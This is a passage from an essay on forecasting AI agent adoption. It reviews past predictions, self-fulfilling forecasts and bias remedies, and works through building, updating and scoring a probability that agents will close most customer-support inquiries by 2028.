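Newport also reports his broader claim that the language models behind agents would never be able to deliver what companies had promised. That claim sets no deadline and can't be settled yet, but agents' gains on the Remote Labor Index since then are evidence against it. Newport's own observation, that other kinds of work had no equivalent of Claude Code, was reasonable in January 2026 but out of date within months, by which time OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff were producing most of their AI output with Codex.

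In Gartner's June announcement, one of its analysts also said that current models couldn't achieve complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time. That was a fair description of most models in mid-2025, but a company that treated it as a lasting limit would have based its 2026 plans on an outdated view of what models could do.

*AI 2027* did better on agents than Altman or the strongest sceptics because it treated programming separately. It predicted that in 2025 agents for personal errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming, and both happened. It was too optimistic about measurable progress, which ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, it expected a score of 85% on a test of software fixes by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which was about $20 billion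 a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

Other forecasters erred in the same directions. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one forecaster reported that their December 2024 predictions were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI revenue. Discounting every optimistic AI forecast by the same amount would therefore have improved the test predictions and worsened the revenue predictions.

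### Forecasts that help cause their own outcome

A forecast about agents can change how many companies build them. In its August announcement, Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind. If enough of them believed it, they would add agents to their products and move the market towards the 40% that Gartner forecast.

Suppose that 20% of applications would contain agents if nobody published a forecast, and that every ten points in a published forecast add five points to the outcome. If f is the forecast and y the outcome, both in per cent, then

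y = 20 + 0.5f.

A forecast of 40% comes exactly true. A forecast of 60% leads to an outcome of 50%, so the forecaster misses by only ten points and looks well informed, even though the forecast itself caused 30 of those 50 points. A good record on such questions may therefore reflect a forecaster's influence rather than their knowledge.

Forecasts can gain influence as others repeat them. The consulting firm Deloitte cites Gartner's prediction that agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 as a sign of undeniable momentum, although a prediction isn't evidence that anything has happened. Deloitte also repeats Gartner's forecast that more than 40% of agent projects will fail by 2027, but says they will fail because older computer systems can't support them. Gartner, in its announcement, had blamed rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. A reader who saw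 the number in both places might think the two firms had reached it independently.

Expectations seem to lead more easily to trials of agents than to successful use. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 38% of organisations were piloting agents but only 11% were using them in production. Gartner (2025) found that 81% of marketing-technology leaders were piloting or had introduced agents, and that 45% of those with agents thought vendors' products fell short of promised performance. A forecast about how many firms will try agents is therefore more likely to be self-fulfilling than one about how much work agents will do.

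The expectation that AI will be deployed mainly as copilots can be self-fulfilling. A company that expects people to check every step will buy software that requires approval, train staff to give that approval, and never write the tests that would let an agent work alone. Two years later, agents will perform badly at that company, and its managers will feel that their expectation was right.

Some forecasts instead make the outcome they predict less likely. Gartner's prediction of cancelled projects might make managers plan more carefully, so that fewer projects fail. It could also make cancelling a project feel normal. Researchers could measure the effect by sending the forecast to a random half of a group of managers and comparing what the two halves do over the next year.

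### Remedies and the evidence for them

Registering forecasts before the results come in makes mistakes harder to hide. In METR's first trial, the programmers' estimate after the work (20%) was so close to their earlier forecast (24%) that they had probably kept the belief they started with. If nobody had recorded the forecast, the later estimate would have looked like a lesson from experience. However, registration can't prevent bias in choices made before anything is recorded. METR's follow-up required programmers to describe each task before the coin flip, but they had already introduced bias by deciding which tasks to submit. Researchers should therefore also record which people and tasks dropped out, and why.

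In blind scoring, the judges don't know which answer would support which side. OpenAI's GDPval used it, and it would also help identify renamed products. Researchers could remove the names and slogans from 100 product descriptions, ask two people to place each product on Feng and colleagues' scale, and compare their ratings with the original labels to estimate roughly how much of the growth in "agents" is renaming. The descriptions might still misstate what the products do, so the scorers would also need to try some of them.

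Blinding isn't always possible. The programmers in METR's study knew when they were using AI, which could have affected the times they reported. The researchers used screen recordings as a partial check.

Another remedy is for people with opposed expectations to design a test together. Someone who believes in agents could choose the model, scaffold and budget, while a sceptic chooses the tasks and the standard for passing. Before the test, they would agree in writing which result would change each person's mind. The sceptic then can't use a poor setup and blame the technology for the failure, and the believer can't pick easy tasks. This fits well with the elicitation tests for real limits, but none of the studies described here tried it, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

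METR's trial shows that testers need to disagree about the outcome, not just come from different fields. The economists and machine-learning experts had very different training, but their average forecasts were one percentage point apart and both had the wrong sign. A panel split equally between the two groups would not have corrected this shared error.

The same result weakens the case for relying on people without a financial stake, since they can still share a belief that nearly everyone holds. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, but the economists were mostly academics and doctoral students with no tools to sell. The economists could earn money by being accurate, yet their forecasts were further from the truth than those of the programmers who used the tools.

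METR suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, instead of the people doing the work, because they may have a more grounded view of what AI adds. That is plausible, but METR hasn't tested it, and a manager who approved a large AI budget also has a stake in the answer. A company could test it with little effort by asking managers, staff and outsiders to predict the results of its next several controlled trials, then giving more weight to whichever group came closest.

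## How to build and score a forecast

Forecasters who have allowed for their own biases still have to turn the evidence into a probability. Customer support is a convenient field to practise on because an AI system can either answer customers by itself or draft replies for an employee to check. The numbers in the worked example below are invented.

In December 2026, a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that autonomous agents will close more than half of the customer inquiries at 20 named companies in the last quarter of 2028. An inquiry counts as closed by an agent only if no employee read the agent's replies before the customer got them. The companies have agreed to publish the figure by March 2029.

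A forecaster can't take the figure from the trade press, because companies report different measures. IT Brief New Zealand, describing research by Forrester, reports that AI is involved in 96% of inquiries at Anthropic, resolves 90% at Heathrow Airport, and handles between 68% and 80% at companies such as Rocket Money and TeamSystem. Involvement doesn't measure autonomy, since a copilot that drafted every reply for an employee would be involved in 100% of inquiries.

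### Starting from a trend

Suppose agents closed 10% of inquiries at the 20 companies in late 2025 and 20% in late 2026. Adding ten points a year would bring the share to 40% by late 2028. Doubling every year would bring it to 80%, and to an impossible 160% a year later. New technologies more often follow an S-curve, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain.

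The simplest S-curve is a straight line in log-odds. The odds of a share s are s/(1 − s), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Going from 10% to 20% in a year raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4 and the log-odds from −2.20 to −1.39, a gain of 0.81. A share of 50% has log-odds of zero, so if the log-odds keep rising at that rate, agents reach half of all inquiries after about 1.7 more years (1.39/0.81). The curve gives 36% for late 2027, 56% for late 2028 and 74% for late 2029.

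With only two readings, a small error in either changes the forecast a lot. If the 2025 share was really 12%, the curve takes 2.3 years to reach 50%, which is past the deadline. If it was 8%, the curve takes 1.3 years.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments), forecast the driverless share of US ride-hailing trips by extending a trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he starts from 0.27% in late 2024 and doubles it each year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Doubling the odds instead would give nearly the same figure for 2027 but 14.8% for 2030, so the choice of curve hardly matters while the share is small. The median expert in the same survey expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thinks the experts paid too little attention to regulation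 and to the physical work of expanding city by city.

He also did a pre-mortem, which means imagining that the forecast has failed and working out why. Lenient regulators and a sudden conversion of existing Teslas could make his figure too low. A backlash after an accident could make it too high, and a single year without growth would halve his 2030 figure to 8.6%. He also noticed that the 0.27% covers only Waymo, while the question covers every company.

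### When the curve breaks

A curve is useful only if every point on it measures the same thing. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", which almost doubled reported use, according to TechInformed. Before the change, adoption had grown by 68% in a year, or 3.9 percentage points, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which implies a level just under 10%. At the end of 2025 it was about 18%. Anyone who joined the two series would mistake the effect of the new wording for more than a year of growth. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* guards against this problem in its questions about jobs by settling them under the 2025 occupational categories, even if the government later changes those categories.

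The product can also change. The automated share of Claude chats rose from 43% in Anthropic's February 2025 report to 49% in its September report, then fell to 45% by November, when a straight line would have put it above 50%. Anthropic notes that it had changed the product in between, for example by letting Claude create files.

A ceiling on agents' share is harder to detect. Some customers may always insist on a person, and some complaints may always need one. If agents' share can never exceed K, the forecaster can do the same log-odds calculation with s/K in place of s.

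| Ceiling | Share in late 2027 | Time from now to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 1.7 years |
| 60% | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 45% | 31% | Never |

All three curves fit the first two readings perfectly, and even at a third reading they would differ by only a few points. So the forecaster has to judge the ceiling from the kinds of inquiries customers send.

Some series are erratic. In KPMG's survey of companies, the share deploying agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. An S-curve through those points gives 64% for the fourth quarter, but the reported share was 26%. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, thinks the fall doesn't reflect what leading firms are doing. Respondents may also have become stricter about what they call an agent.

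### Building the forecast from causes

The forecaster can also list what would have to be true by late 2028 for agents to close half of the inquiries.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Agents can handle at least half of inquiries as well as employees do | 0.8 |
| If so, they cost less than supervised use, counting the cost of mistakes | 0.7 |
| If both hold, laws and company rules let them reply without approval | 0.6 |

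Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. Tests that run a copilot without the person are the best evidence for the first number. The second depends mainly on liability and the time needed to check the AI's work, and the third on published laws and their start dates.

The second and third probabilities have to be conditional, meaning that each assumes the earlier conditions hold. The rule is

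P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Multiplying the overall probabilities of the three conditions would be correct only if the conditions were independent. They are related, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes also costs less to use and is easier to permit. Suppose incapable agents would have only a 10% chance of being cheaper, and agents that failed either of the first two conditions would have a 30% chance of being permitted. The overall chance of being cheaper is then 58%, and of being permitted 47%. Multiplying these by the 80% chance of being capable gives 22%, but the chance of meeting all three conditions is 34%.

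Meeting some conditions can also make another less likely. If capable, cheap agents put thousands of support staff out of work, politicians may be more likely to restrict them. So the forecaster should imagine that the first two conditions have come true before choosing the third number.

Three or four conditions are usually enough for a forecast, and a long list can make almost anything look unlikely. Multiplying ten 90% chances gives about 35%, and people who list ten conditions rarely give any of them 99%.

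The list may also be incomplete. Companies could be slow to adopt agents that meet all three conditions, or could deploy agents that aren't good enough, as Catalini and colleagues expect. If agents have an 85% chance of passing half when all three conditions hold and a 5% chance otherwise, the total is 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.66 × 0.05, or about 0.32, which is close enough to 0.34 that the correction can be ignored here.

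#### Reconciling the two estimates

The trend gave a share of 56% for late 2028. To turn that into a probability that the share will exceed half, the forecaster needs to know how far off such projections tend to be. In log-odds, a share of 56% is 0.24 and a share of half is zero. If two-year errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, the projection is 0.3 standard deviations above zero, and the chance of exceeding half is about 62%.

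Averaging 62% and 34% straight away would hide why they differ. Extrapolating the trend means assuming that agents will take over the next 30% of inquiries as easily as the first 20%, which were probably password resets and questions about deliveries. The list of causes covers the harder inquiries but leaves out how fast agents have been gaining. To check the list, a forecaster can ask what the same reasoning would have predicted two years ago for 2026. If it would have ruled out today's 20%, it is probably too pessimistic.

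Suppose she decides there is a 30% chance that agents will stall below half, whatever their growth so far. Her trend estimate then falls from 0.62 to 0.7 × 0.62, or 0.43. The gap between 0.43 and 0.34 is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so she settles on 0.4.

### Which news should change the forecast

A good indicator is much more likely under one outcome than the other and can be observed well before the forecast's deadline. Gartner (2025) predicts that no Fortune 500 company will have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This prediction is fairly easy to check but useless as an indicator here, because it would probably come true whether agents closed 30% or 90% of inquiries.

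Companies' stated plans are more useful. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of US firms expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that adoption at the end of June was in line with that. Over the longer period that TechInformed describes, however, use first fell short of expectations, then grew faster than expected, and roughly matched expectations by late 2025. A survey of support managers' plans could therefore help forecast the next six months, if it asked about replies that nobody checks.

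Three indicators would be enough for this forecast: the companies' half-year figures, any new law giving customers a right to deal with a human, and blind comparisons of agents' replies with employees' replies. The forecaster should decide in advance how much each would change her estimate, since it's easy to explain away contrary evidence once it arrives.

She thinks that if agents are going to pass half by late 2028, there is a 60% chance that at least five of the 20 companies will report a share above 40% in their half-year figures in July 2027. If agents aren't going to pass half, she puts the chance at 20%. That result is three times as likely in the first case, so seeing it should triple her odds, from 2 to 3 (a probability of 40%) to 2 to 1 (67%).

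If fewer than five companies report such a share, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, which halves her odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. She gives a 36% chance (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) that at least five will. The probability-weighted average of her two possible forecasts is therefore 0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25% = 40%, which matches her current forecast. The two should always match, so if both results would raise her forecast, her current one is too low.

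She also has to avoid counting the same news twice. An August press report about the same five companies adds almost no new evidence, but if she treated it as another factor of three, her forecast would rise from 67% to 86%.

News about capability should probably move this forecast less than people expect. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress that experts expected in eight months had arrived in under three weeks. A surprise like that should raise the probability of the first of the three conditions, capability. But even certainty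 about capability would raise the product of the three probabilities only from 0.34 to 0.42, because cost and permission would still be in doubt.

### Scoring the result

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no | Average score if the true probability is 40% |
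|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 67% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last column shows why people use this score. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 40% would therefore expect a worse score if she announced a bolder number. If she changes her forecast, she can average the score over time. Someone who said 40% for the first year and 67% for the second would score about 0.23 if the answer was yes.

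One result can't show whether a forecaster is any good. Even if 40% is exactly the right probability, that forecast will score worse than a forecast of 50% two times in five. The forecaster could make a separate forecast for each of the 20 companies, but one new law could push all 20 the same way, so they would amount to far fewer than 20 independent tests. Adding questions about other fields would be better.

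Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, and that forecasters can be judged only against one another. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, the public's median forecast scored about 0.10 on one set of questions and 0.15 on another (lower is better). The higher score doesn't mean the public got worse at forecasting. Our forecaster should therefore compare herself with others who answered the same questions, or with a simple rule such as "extend the trend".

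In February 2026, play-money traders on Manifold gave a 33% chance that the best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, would be at least 40% by the end of the year (Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November. If the market settles on that figure, the forecast's squared error will be 0.67², or 0.45. The market might settle on a different figure, because its rules switch to the newest official version if a comparable successor to the index appears first, and a harder version could bring the best score back below 40%.

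### Live forecasts and how they would settle

Several public forecasts deal with the adoption or autonomy of agents. Most have few participants, and some of the values below are months old.

Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts without betting, has the questions closest to whether agents will dominate. In October 2025, nine forecasters estimated that 29.2% of the tasks Americans did in 2025 would be "primarily automated" in 2029 (Metaculus' *What percent of workforce tasks performed in 2025 by humans will be* (2025)). By June 2026, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* had a median forecast of 9.75% for 2030, with the middle half of the distribution from 4.3% to 19.9%. These forecasts are compatible because AI can take over a third of an office's tasks without fully replacing anyone. Both questions will be hard to settle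 because no regular statistic records whether a person or AI does each task, or whether AI eliminated a particular job.

The relevant question with the most forecasters measures AI use, which includes the use of copilots. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that 51.7% of US workers would use AI daily in 2030 (48 forecasters) and 66.9% in 2035 (62 forecasters), up from 15% in May 2026. In log-odds, these forecasts rise by about 0.45 a year until 2030 and 0.13 a year afterwards, so forecasters seem to expect a ceiling. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be* mention that daily use may level off fairly low, and that workers may under-report it because they don't notice AI inside ordinary software.

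In June 2026, 12 people forecasting on a similar Metaculus question, *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*, expected 71.4% in 2029. That is about 20 points higher than the 51.7% forecast for a year later, when the share should be higher if AI use is growing. Differences in wording might explain part of the gap, but it is still a good reason to give little weight to any forecast from a dozen people.

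Only one of the Metaculus questions describes delegation in any detail. In November 2024, 19 forecasters thought 84% of US remote workers would give AI an independent task of more than an hour at least three times a week in 2030 (Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024)). The question is closed to new forecasts and is scheduled to settle on 31 December 2029, the day before the year it covers begins.

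A question's deadline and detailed rules can decide its outcome by themselves. Mayland gave AI only a 2% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027, mainly because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after a proof is published. Even a correct proof published in 2026 couldn't count by then.

In March 2026, Manifold's traders gave *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* an 11% chance. Three judges chosen in advance will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026 and decide whether each came mainly from an agent given a single high-level goal. Their test is an unusually good definition of autonomy, but they may have to rely on what the researchers disclose. The papers are also from six months before the date in the title. The market's creator has a $1,000 bet on "no" and also trades in the market,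 although the judges' votes determine the result.

Two other Manifold markets concern what agents can do. In *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, traders in March 2026 gave 2027 a 65% chance. They also left 2% on 2025, which had already ended without it, a sign of how little attention this market of seven traders gets. In *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months. METR's latest estimate is about 3.6 months, but it uses a new set of harder tasks. The market's rules allow a new set only if it is a "clear successor with comparable difficulty", so somebody will have to judge whether this one qualifies.

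In October 2025, ten forecasters gave a 28% chance of "yes" on Metaculus' *Will any regulatory body ban the deployment of AI agents* (2025), which covers OECD countries before 2030. If the question is read literally, one agency's ban on one type of agent might be enough for a "yes", and that would be weak evidence of whether agents will be permitted in customer support elsewhere.

In November 2025, Manifold's market *Will AI replace most people in call-centers by 2030?* stood at 79%. "Replace most people" could mean that AI answers most calls or that call centres employ less than half as many staff. If cheap agents lead customers to call twice as often, AI could answer half of the calls without any job losses. Gartner's prediction that every large company will still have some human support in 2028 is compatible with either meaning.

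Expert panels avoid the problem of thin markets but can settle questions in unusual ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario may think it very unlikely that most of the panel will.

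It also helps to know who took part in a forecasting survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in an earlier survey were about right on 2025 benchmarks and too low on revenue. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that the participants were fairly junior, had short timelines and a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and mostly came through one organisation's newsletter and posts on X. Their record on benchmarks is a reason to trust their forecasts of the Remote Labor Index, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of whether a hospital will let an agent work alone.

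An official survey would settle such questions better. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a new AI supplement to the Census Bureau's business survey. The supplement covers firms, business functions and workers' tasks. If the Bureau added a question about whether an employee approves the AI's work before it takes effect, and kept the same wording for several years, forecasters could use the answers to settle questions about customer support and many other fields.
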